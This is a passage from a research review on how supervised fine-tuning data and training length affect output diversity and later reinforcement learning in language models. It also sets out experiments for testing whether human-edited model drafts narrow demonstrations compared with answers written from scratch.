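Dang and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, for ten passes over 30,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. The share of problems the models solved at the first attempt, or pass@1, kept rising, but their chance of solving a problem at least once in 4 or 32 attempts peaked much earlier and then fell. The researchers also sampled 100 solutions from Gemma for each test problem. The final answers, the sequences of arithmetic operations and the embeddings all became more alike as training continued.

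A model can be more likely than another to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it within four. A model that is right half the time on every problem has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@4 of 94%. If another model is right 90% of the time on three fifths of the problems and never right on the rest, its pass@1 is higher, at 54%, but its pass@4 is only 60%. With longer SFT, Gemma moved in this direction. There were more problems that it nearly always solved and more that it nearly always missed.

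The researchers then continued training with GRPO. Models improved slowly from the last SFT checkpoint and faster from an earlier, more diverse one. The best starting point was an average of the weights from an early and a late checkpoint, which combined the late model's accuracy with much of the early model's variety. So a developer may be able to recover some exploration without collecting new demonstrations.

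The effect was weaker in a larger model. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, its chance of success in 16 or 32 attempts kept rising, though more slowly, while pass@1 climbed steadily.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) reports a more alarming result for programming. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on 5,000 problems with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and saved copies at points between one and nearly six passes through the data. Each copy then went through the same 400 steps of GRPO. The table shows averages over three runs. The third column comes from a quick test run every 50 steps with 20 samples per problem, and the last two come from a fuller test with 128 samples per problem.

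| Passes through the SFT data | pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL, quick test | pass@10 before RL, fuller test | pass@10 after RL, fuller test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

Aphale and Liu emphasise the quick test, in which the model that looked best before RL did worst during RL, by 32.5 percentage points. In the fuller test, the gap between the same two models after RL was only 4.4 points, and the model with 1.9 passes had the best result. RL also lowered pass@10 for all five models in that test. The effect is mostly in the same direction in both tests, but its size depends heavily on the test.

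Their explanation starts from the size of the signal in GRPO. If a model is right with probability p and samples g answers, the expected variance of the scores within a group is

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

With groups of eight, this is about 0.20 when p is 35% and 0.017 when p is 2%. Once p falls below 8.3%, more than half of the groups contain only wrong answers. In one run, the model with the most SFT fell to 2% during RL, and by then it could learn nothing from most groups. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, was right 35% to 41% of the time before RL. It improved slightly during RL at every amount of SFT, and more SFT did not harm it.

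The formula applies to a single problem, but Aphale and Liu use it with averages over many. A model that is right half the time on every problem gives GRPO the largest possible signal, while one that always solves half the problems and never solves the others has the same average but gives no signal. Dang and colleagues found that long SFT pushes problems towards being always or never solved, so a moderate average accuracy doesn't guarantee much signal.

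A loss of variety may not have caused the failure. Before RL, all five Qwen models had about a 90% to 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, so SFT had not removed the successful solutions. Aphale and Liu measured variety before RL by the entropy of the model's choice of its first token. That entropy fell from 0.227 to 0.120 as SFT continued, but a model can begin every answer with the same word and still solve the problem in different ways. The experiment changed only how long the model trained, so it shows a danger of repetition but doesn't test the effect of uniform demonstrations.

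The risk may extend to other tasks. *Light-IF* (2025), a paper on following complex instructions, reports that SFT lowered entropy even on prompts outside the training set and that this hurt later RL. In *E3-TIR* (2026), a paper on models that use software tools, models that had SFT first started RL strongly but later stagnated, and their attempts fell into fewer distinct groups.

### Choosing where to start

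A developer with several fine-tuned models usually starts RL from the one with the best test score. To see how well this works, Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using more than a million hours of processor time. The demonstrations were solutions from existing datasets, and those for Llama 3 8B came from QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1. All models then went through GRPO.

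Scores after SFT only moderately predicted scores after RL, explaining 43% of the variation for Llama. Training for more passes over the same examples raised scores after SFT, but scores after RL stopped improving or fell. Training on the shortest solutions also raised SFT scores quickly, but those models scored clearly lower after RL than models trained on a random selection. Kang and colleagues conclude that a high score after SFT can reflect simpler or more homogeneous data.

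The chance of success in 64 attempts (pass@64) predicted how models would rank after RL better than the chance of success in one attempt (pass@1). Across two families of models and two kinds of experiment, the correlation between the rankings before and after RL was 0.69 to 0.78 for pass@1 and 0.92 to 0.98 for pass@64, where 1 means that the order stayed the same. A developer who relied on pass@1 would therefore often choose a reasonable model but might miss the best one.

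Pass@64 measures whether at least one of a model's 64 attempts is right, which is closer to what RL needs than variety in general. A model can score well by being accurate, by trying many approaches, or both. The result therefore supports the sampling argument but doesn't show that diverse demonstrations cause better RL. With Qwen3 4B, models trained on different amounts of SFT data finished RL with similar scores.

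*Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* (Li et al., 2026) measures variety more directly. It compares rules for when to stop SFT before RL on mathematics, one based on accuracy and the others on entropy and self-BLEU, a score for how much the wording of a model's answers overlaps. Stopping when diversity peaked consistently led to better results after RL than stopping when accuracy peaked. The paper's explanation is that the model can drift too far from the base model's distribution before it overfits in the usual sense.

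Entropy is useful as a warning, but raising it artificially may not help. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that rewarding a model for higher entropy during SFT made its token choices less certain without improving its chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. Some of the extra variety was presumably noise. For example, occasionally writing a random word in the middle of a calculation makes a model's output more diverse without teaching it a second method.

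Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give a reason for this and propose a better method, GEM. Ordinary SFT keeps lowering the probability of every alternative to the demonstrated token, even sensible ones. A simple reward for entropy counteracts this most strongly for the least likely tokens, many of which are nonsense. In its basic form, GEM takes probability only from the token the model currently rates most likely, and it stops once the demonstrated token has become the most likely.

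Li, Chen and colleagues tested GEM, a gentler version of SFT, on Llama 3.1 8B, with demonstrations written by GPT-4 and several other models. Entropy was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with ordinary SFT. On a set of programming problems, the two models did about equally well on direct generation (32.6% and 32.7%), but the GEM model solved 82.5% within 100 attempts, compared with 75.5% for the SFT model. They expect this variety to help RL but leave testing that to later work. Their result also shows that the same demonstrations can produce quite different amounts of variety, depending on how a developer trains on them.

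### Whether varied demonstrations help

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), has the most relevant result on the variety of the data, which is a separate factor from the length of SFT and the choice of loss function. Models trained with SFT on a carefully mixed dataset did substantially better than models trained only on solutions from a larger model. The researchers also used a language model to label the method in each solution. They found that larger datasets contained more rare methods, and that these methods helped models solve new kinds of problem.

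This supports the idea that a single source of demonstrations can leave out something useful, even when that source is a stronger model. It is not direct evidence about exploration, because the paper presents SFT on good data as an alternative to RL. The phrase "carefully mixed" also matters, because a mixture can differ from a single source in difficulty and accuracy as well as in its range of methods. Adding more authors to a dataset therefore may not improve it.

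Other results suggest that a single teacher can be good enough. Ding and colleagues reached their best scores with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 alone. Their average estimated ceiling after RL rose from 76.8 with 1,000 solutions to 78.2 with 102,000 of mixed difficulty and 82.3 with 889,000. If larger sets contain more rare methods, one model may supply much of the variety that RL needs, given enough solutions. The Olmo 3 line with broader sources also finished less accurate on school mathematics than the line with two teachers. This is weak evidence against mixing, because only the two-teacher line reasoned in writing before answering. Neither result compares several teachers with one while holding everything else constant.

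The kind of behaviour in the demonstrations may matter more than how many authors wrote them. *ASTER* (2026) compares several sets of demonstrations for models that solve problems with software tools. Demonstrations with many rounds of tool use kept entropy highest throughout RL, while other sets led to an early collapse. In *Behavior Injection*, Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025) added exploratory behaviour to demonstrations. According to Kang and colleagues, this lowered scores after SFT but improved results after RL.

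Editing could easily remove such behaviour. A draft solution might contain a false start, a check and a second attempt by another method. An editor who wants a clear answer will probably delete the false start and perhaps the check. The demonstration then reads better, but it no longer shows a model how to recover when its first idea fails. Developers could prevent this by instructing editors to correct mistakes but leave the search for a solution visible.

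### Could edited drafts preserve exploration?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, and models wrote most of the demonstrations. None of the experiments compares human-edited drafts with answers people wrote from scratch, and Ding and colleagues leave human-written solutions to future work. Conclusions about draft editing can therefore rest only on analogy, and one analogy favours editing.

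An edited draft may resemble what the model would have written on its own. SFT would then have less to change, and the model might keep more of the strategies it learned in pretraining. This is plausible because training on a token raises the score the model assigns to it in proportion to 1 minus the token's current probability. The score of a token with probability 1% therefore rises about ten times as much as that of a token with probability 90%.

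The difference in predictability could be large. In the comparison of fine-tuning data described earlier, human answers had a perplexity of 7.04 for a smaller Llama model, while its own answers had 1.32. If an edited draft keeps 70% of the model's tokens and the other 30% are as hard to predict as ordinary human text, its perplexity is

exp(0.7 × log 1.32 + 0.3 × log 7.04) ≈ 2.2

This is much closer to the model's own text than to a person's. The true figure would depend on the edits, since people change a draft where the model went wrong, and their corrections may be especially hard for the model to predict.

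Research on SFT before RL offers some support. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* reports that a model loses earlier knowledge mainly from training on tokens to which the base model gives a low probability. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that solutions can contain correct steps the model would be unlikely to take on its own, and that training on every step equally can leave the model worse off after RL. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that SFT causes more forgetting than RL, in which a model learns from its own answers.

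If this reasoning is right, a demonstration written from scratch could harm exploration even though it adds variety to the dataset. A person's solution might use a trick that the model can't yet carry out reliably. Training on it would disturb the model's ordinary methods without giving it a dependable new one. Repairing one wrong step in the model's own solution would correct a nearly successful attempt while leaving most of those methods unchanged.

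But many small changes in the same direction can still remove variety, for example when every edited draft keeps the metaphor the model uses most. Staying close to the base model protects exploration only if the trained model still sometimes uses the base model's rare strategies.

Kang and colleagues' results also count against the idea. The shortest solutions in their data were closer to the model's original answers and easier to learn, but models trained on them did worse after RL. Those solutions were also simpler, so the harm may have come from a lack of hard reasoning rather than from familiarity. Their experiment doesn't cover edited drafts of difficult solutions, which would be familiar without being simple.

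The idea also depends on which model wrote the draft. The drafts for *HelpSteer3* came from a pool of models, and a laboratory will often use its best assistant to write drafts for a new base model. Such drafts may differ from the new model's own output almost as much as a person's writing does. To get the benefit, the laboratory would have to sample drafts from the new model itself, which may be too weak to write drafts worth editing.

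Preserving a model's existing abilities can also conflict with teaching it something new. The words an editor adds are often the ones the model was least likely to produce, so they are the most disruptive part of the demonstration, but they are also the reason for paying an editor. If a developer reduces the influence of improbable tokens to protect exploration, the editor's corrections will probably lose influence first. Llama 3.2 3B almost never solved a problem before SFT, so preserving its original distribution would have preserved mainly its failures. Edited drafts seem most likely to help exploration when the model already has several workable strategies that need only small repairs.

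## Experiments that could test for harm, task by task

A laboratory with a few hundred annotators and a base model small enough to train many times could run the missing comparison between edited drafts and demonstrations written from scratch. To test all three premises of the argument for harm, it would have to measure the variety of the demonstrations, the variety of the trained assistants' answers, and how well each assistant does on each type of task.

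### Four datasets from one set of prompts

Suppose researchers choose 2,000 prompts covering all the types of task and want five answers to each prompt in every dataset. They recruit 300 annotators and randomly assign 100 to each of three groups:

- Members of the from-scratch group write their answers without a draft.
- In the shared-draft group, the five people who answer a prompt all edit the same draft.
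- In the separate-drafts group, each of the five edits a different draft.

The fourth dataset consists of the unedited drafts that the separate-drafts group received. Each dataset has 10,000 demonstrations, and each annotator produces 100.

If the separate-drafts group's answers are more alike than those written from scratch, starting from a model's text makes the data less varied. If the shared-draft group's answers are even more alike, the additional similarity comes from giving everyone the same text. Comparing the edited answers with the unedited drafts shows how much variety the editors added.

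Five models could each write one draft for every prompt, with the shared draft picked at random from the five. Both editing groups would then work from drafts of the same average quality and length. If the shared drafts all came from the best model, a difference between the groups might reflect draft quality. A laboratory that drafts with only one model would need to repeat the experiment with five samples from that model, because five models probably supply more variety than five samples from one.

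The assistants should train on all five answers to each prompt, because sharing a draft can only matter when training uses several answers to a prompt. If a developer kept one answer per prompt at random, every demonstration in both edited datasets would be an edit of a randomly chosen model's draft, so the two datasets would be statistically the same.

Researchers should assign people to groups rather than switch each person between methods, because someone who edits drafts all morning may write like a model in the afternoon. Padmakumar and He's design allowed this carry-over. A short unaided writing test beforehand would let researchers balance the groups for skill.

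Editors should also be free to leave a draft unchanged or replace it completely, and all the assigned prompts need to stay in the data. Leaving out perfect and unhelpful drafts, as Wang and colleagues did, would remove these cases from the editing group without removing comparable prompts from the from-scratch group.

The cost is moderate, at about $133,000 before recruitment, checking and computing. This assumes that writing an answer takes 20 minutes and editing one takes 10, so the three groups work about 6,700 hours in total, and that they earn $20 an hour, the average that *Beemo* paid its editors.

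### Training the assistants

The researchers then fine-tune the same base model separately on each dataset, with the same settings and number of passes. They repeat each run with several random seeds, which fix random choices such as the order of the examples. Every model then goes through identical preference optimization and RL, and the researchers test it on new prompts after each of the three stages. This can show when a difference disappears and help avoid exaggerating one that preference optimization later removes.

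Repeating the experiment on a second base model would help separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this for cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two base models on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data.

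The same method could easily be used to test for a lack of variety, although that is a different problem from bias, and the two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, differed in more than their pretraining text. Given the same assistant-style opening, the base version of Llama already tends to compare time to a river, while the base version of Olmo tends to compare it to a thief. If each model keeps using its own metaphor just as often, whichever dataset it is trained on, the demonstrations have little influence. Agreement between the two models would be harder to interpret because they probably share much of their pretraining text.

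### Better data and narrower data

An assistant trained on edited drafts might do better because its demonstrations were more accurate, or worse because they were shorter, regardless of how varied they were. The lengths can differ a lot, as they did in *Beemo*.

To control for quality, raters who don't know how each answer was produced can score all the demonstrations. The researchers then pick answers to the same prompt with similar scores and lengths from each dataset, and train more assistants on only these matched answers. Comparing the assistants trained on the full datasets shows which method produces the better assistant. Matching removes any advantage that editing has in quality, so comparing the assistants trained on matched answers comes closer to showing whether variety itself matters.

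Matching can also remove much of the difference in variety between the datasets. If raters like the tidy structure of model prose, the from-scratch answers kept after matching will be those most like a model's. Researchers should therefore measure the variety of the matched datasets again before training on them. If it no longer differs, comparing the assistants can't show the effects of variety.

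Comparing equal numbers of examples isolates the effect of the method, but a separate experiment should compare equal budgets, since that is the choice a laboratory faces. With the times assumed above, the budget for 10,000 answers written from scratch would pay for 20,000 edited ones, enough to cover 4,000 prompts instead of 2,000. The variety of the extra prompts might make up for some of the variety lost among the answers to each prompt.

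The editing software can record how long people work. For existing datasets without such records, *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) proposes estimating effort from the text before and after editing. Its test data include timed human edits of a model's answers to accounting questions.

### Writers who secretly use a chatbot

The from-scratch group is a fair comparison only if its members write without a model's help. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that crowd workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries it collected, though it collected only 46. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) then tested countermeasures on 720 workers. Estimated use was 27.6% without countermeasures and 15.9% when the researchers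 told workers directly not to use a model and showed them the source text as an image, so they couldn't copy it.

Those estimates are three years old, and chatbots have since become better and more common. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 said they had seen model-written answers in their data. This figure doesn't measure what share of the answers were model-written, and it leaves out any cases the researchers failed to notice.

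Covert use hides part of the effect. If a share c of the supposedly unaided answers resemble edited drafts, the measured difference between the groups in any average feature is

measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

In the earlier example, water images appeared in 15% of metaphors that people wrote alone and 60% of edited drafts. A c of 16% would shrink the measured difference from 45 percentage points to about 38. The experiment would still detect an effect that large, but it might miss a small one.

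Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliable detection isn't yet feasible for this kind of data, so a detector is a poor basis for deleting suspicious answers. Asking workers whether they used a model isn't enough either. Veselovsky and colleagues caught 31 workers with strict checks, such as impossibly fast completion, and only 11 of them admitted to using one. Deleting suspicious answers would also remove honest writers whose style resembles a chatbot's, which would make the from-scratch data look more varied than people's writing is.

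A supervised subgroup would be more reliable. If 20 of the 100 from-scratch writers worked on computers without internet access, researchers could check whether the other 80 wrote more similar answers. A detector could still help estimate how much covert use there was across a whole group. *MixDetect* (2026) scores how likely AI is to have edited each word of a text. Its overall estimate falls when people edit model text and hardly changes when they edit other people's text, so it might also indicate how much of a model's draft remains after editing.

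Telling people not to use chatbots can itself change their work. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment, directly asking people not to use them lowered the share of essential keywords they kept in their own summaries by 6.2%. All three groups should therefore get the same instruction, which for editors means using no model text except the draft.

### One main outcome for each type of task

Researchers who use many prompts and measures could find harm or its absence somewhere by chance, so they should choose one main outcome for each type of task before they see any results. For factual questions, that outcome has two parts because an average can hide rare but serious errors.

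| Type of task | Main outcome | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and medical questions | Accuracy, and the share of questions with a serious error in at least one of ten answers | Experts who don't know which assistant answered decide what is serious |
| Uncertain questions with checkable answers | Expected calibration error, with agreement among samples as the confidence | Include questions on which the from-scratch writers disagreed |
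| Creative writing | Distinct good ideas among 100 answers to one prompt | Raters remove bad answers before anyone counts ideas |
| Contested questions | Share of the reasonable views on a list that appear somewhere in 100 answers | People from varied backgrounds write the list in advance |
| Mathematics and programming | Problems solved at the first attempt after RL | Every model gets the same number of samples and training steps |

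The 100 answers stand for 100 users who each ask once. A judge model given Jain and colleagues' definitions of a meaningful difference can do most of the counting, but people should check its work on creative writing, where human judgements were least consistent. For contested questions, researchers should also report how many views a single answer includes.

### What three rival views predict

Narrow demonstrations might harm the assistant, the lost variety might be only quality filtering, or the assistant might converge on the base model's favourite answers whoever wrote the demonstrations. These three views make different predictions about the same experiment:

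| Comparison | Narrowing harms | Narrowing is quality filtering | Convergence is latent in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct good ideas after training on edited drafts, compared with from-scratch answers | Fewer | About as many | About equally few with both |
| Chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct | Lower with edited drafts | The same or higher with edited drafts | About the same with both |
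| Training on separate drafts instead of a shared one | Restores good ideas | Mainly adds bad or equivalent answers | Changes little |
| Training on answers matched for quality and length | The loss of good ideas remains | Little difference remains | Little difference before or after matching |
| The same demonstrations with two base models | Both lose good ideas | Both lose mainly errors | Each keeps its own favourite answers |
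| Identical RL afterwards | Less improvement after edited drafts | Equal or greater improvement after edited drafts | About the same improvement after both |

The second row uses the 16-sample measure from Karouzos and colleagues' tests. This measure suits tasks with checkable answers. If training only removes errors, the first attempt should succeed more often, and the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds should not fall.

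Different views may be right about different tasks, and more than one may be partly right about the same task. For example, edited drafts might strengthen a preference that the base model already had. Each base model would then keep its own favourite, as the third view predicts, but would choose it more often after training on edited drafts. The size of that increase would show how much harm the drafts add to what pretraining had already done.

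The third view mostly predicts that nothing will change, but a small experiment can easily miss a real change. Researchers who want to support this view must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that any difference is smaller than that.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose a judge sees two stories written for the same prompt, one from an assistant trained on edited drafts and one from an assistant trained on from-scratch answers, and picks the better one. If the assistants are equally good, each wins 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% with the usual 5% significance test, the researchers need about

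n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

comparisons. Here 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the 80% power, 0.25 is the variance of a fair win-or-lose result, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. Because the difference enters as a square, detecting a win rate of 52.5% would take four times as many, or 3,136.

The 784 comparisons must also be independent. If researchers take four comparisons from each prompt, and results from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, they need 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as many, or about 1,490 comparisons on 373 prompts. If they test five types of task with a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. A 1% threshold brings that chance below 5%, but researchers then need about 1,170 independent comparisons for each test.

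Showing that two assistants are practically equal takes even more data. Suppose researchers regard any win rate between 47% and 53% as unimportant. If the true rate is 50%, they need about 2,380 comparisons for an 80% chance that the 90% confidence interval falls inside those limits.

The number of annotators limits how small an effect on the demonstrations the experiment can detect. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) reports that people's edited drafts stayed closer in style to model text than to the same people's unaided writing. According to a summary of that study in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), 81 people took part, and editing drafts made their styles more alike by 1.42 standard deviations. An experiment with eight people per group could detect an effect that large. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in the variety of ideas would take about 175 per group,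 and 100 per group could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 or more. These figures treat each annotator's score as independent, which is slightly optimistic when the scores measure how similar the annotators' writing is to one another's.

### Why training runs set a separate limit

A thousand comparisons between two trained models show which model is better, but not which dataset is better, because another training run on the same data might have produced a better or worse model.

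Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks comparing datasets for a model that reasons in Greek before they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores on the same questions were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any effect of data or method they had measured. From the standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculated that detecting a difference of 6.3 points with 90% power would take about 11 runs per dataset, and detecting 3.2 points would take about 40.

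Other experiments have found variation of a similar size. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on the tasks singled out as most variable had standard deviations of roughly 3.5 to 4.3 points across five seeds (variances of 12 to 18). *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that one small Llama model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness after the same training, depending on the seed. A laboratory that trained once on each dataset might mistake a difference like that for an effect of draft editing.

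To see how the two limits combine, suppose the win rate between one edited-draft model and one from-scratch model varies with a standard deviation of s = 4 points from one pair of runs to the next. With R pairs and n independent comparisons in total, the standard error of the average win rate, in percentage points, is

√(s²/R + 2,500/n)

Detecting a five-point difference with 80% power requires a standard error of at most 5/2.8, or about 1.8 points. With one pair of runs, the standard error is at least 4 points, however many stories the judge reads. With six pairs, the researchers need about 4,800 comparisons, and with ten pairs, about 1,570. A proper analysis would require slightly more, because six or ten pairs give only a rough estimate of s.

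Kirouane and Petrocheilos's figure of 4.4 is rough because, under the usual assumptions, three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. Some measures vary far less than others. In those three runs, the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%, but all three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek. Response diversity might be as stable as the language of reasoning, in which case testing whether narrow data reduce it would take fewer runs than testing for harm. A pilot with five seeds on one dataset would give an estimate of the standard deviation for each outcome.

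### Cheaper tests with existing data

*Beemo* already contains close equivalents of three of the four datasets. For each of its 2,187 prompts, it has a human-written answer, an unedited model draft and an expert's edit of that draft. Researchers could fine-tune a separate copy of a base model on each version and compare the copies' answers to new prompts, paying only for computing.

It would be best to start by comparing assistants trained on people's own answers with assistants trained on unedited drafts. If their answers are equally varied, edited drafts are unlikely to cause much narrowing at that scale. If the variety differs, assistants trained on edited drafts will show how much of the difference editing removes. The results would be preliminary, because the writers and editors were not randomly assigned and a single answer per prompt can't reveal narrowing within a prompt. Only 585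 of the prompts ask for open-ended writing.

The Aya dataset, a multilingual collection of demonstrations by volunteers, looks even more suitable at first because it labels every example as original or edited. It has 138,844 originals and 65,270 edits. The data card for Cohere For AI's *Aya Dataset* describes the edits as human changes to automatically generated text.

The project's paper, *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), describes the edits differently. About two thirds of them (43,641) revise something another volunteer had written. Another 7,757 revise machine translations of existing examples, and the rest revise examples from other datasets, many of which volunteers had produced by filling in templates. None of these categories consists of drafts by a chat assistant. The published fields don't record an edit's category or the original text, but the project released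 the raw translations separately, so researchers might be able to match some of them to edits.

A simple comparison of Aya's originals and edits would have further problems. Editing made answers 25% longer on average, partly because the guidelines encouraged volunteers to expand short answers into full sentences. Volunteers could also change the prompt, and the project dropped edits that changed fewer than five characters. In each of 12 languages, the five most active people made all the contributions.

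Aya can still help test whether editing alone makes writing more alike. Each example carries an anonymous code for its contributor, so in a language with many volunteers, such as English, which had 130, researchers could compare each person's own compositions with their edits of other people's text. If the edits are also more alike than the compositions, some of the narrowing comes from editing itself rather than the model. The comparison would have to allow for differences between the prompts.

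Simulated editing can show how the effect changes with the amount of draft text in the demonstrations. The easiest version mixes complete demonstrations, with model drafts making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training set and answers people wrote making up the rest. A closer imitation of real editing gives a model a draft and an independent human answer to the same prompt, then asks it to work one, two or three of the person's points into the draft. Researchers would need to measure how much the text changed. *Beemo* asked two models for edits of 20% to 40% in two of its three prompts, but the models went well beyond that range. Across all three prompts, they changed an average of 60% and 80% of the text.

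Simulated edits also introduce the editing model's own habits. Before relying on them, researchers should compare them with human edits of the same drafts. They could do this on a small scale with the accounting answers in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, because people and a model both edited those answers and had the same expert information.

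### Results that would refute each premise

If five edited answers to a prompt contained as many distinct good ideas as five answers by supervised writers, within the limit set in advance, then editing would not narrow the demonstrations for that type of task. If only the shared-draft group produced fewer ideas, editing would narrow the demonstrations only at laboratories that give several annotators the same draft, and they could avoid the problem by handing out different ones.

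The premise that narrow demonstrations narrow the assistant would be wrong if the edited data were clearly less varied but the assistants answered new prompts with equal variety. If a difference appeared after SFT and vanished after preference optimization or RL, the premise would hold for the intermediate model but not for the assistant that people use. A lab with a different sequence of later training could get a different result.

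The premise that a narrower assistant is worse would be wrong if an assistant whose good answers were less varied matched a more varied one on the task's main outcome. The outcomes in the table can show this directly for factual questions, calibration and RL. Creative writing and contested questions need another test, because counting distinct ideas or views is close to measuring diversity itself, so a narrower assistant would score worse almost by definition.

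Researchers could test whether the missing ideas matter by randomly assigning each of several 50-person groups to one of the two assistants and asking everyone to write a short speech. Readers who didn't know which assistant each group had used would then judge each group's 50 speeches as a set, as a teacher or an editor would. If they found the sets from both assistants equally good and equally interesting, the lost variety would have made no difference to them, even if it showed up in a similarity score.
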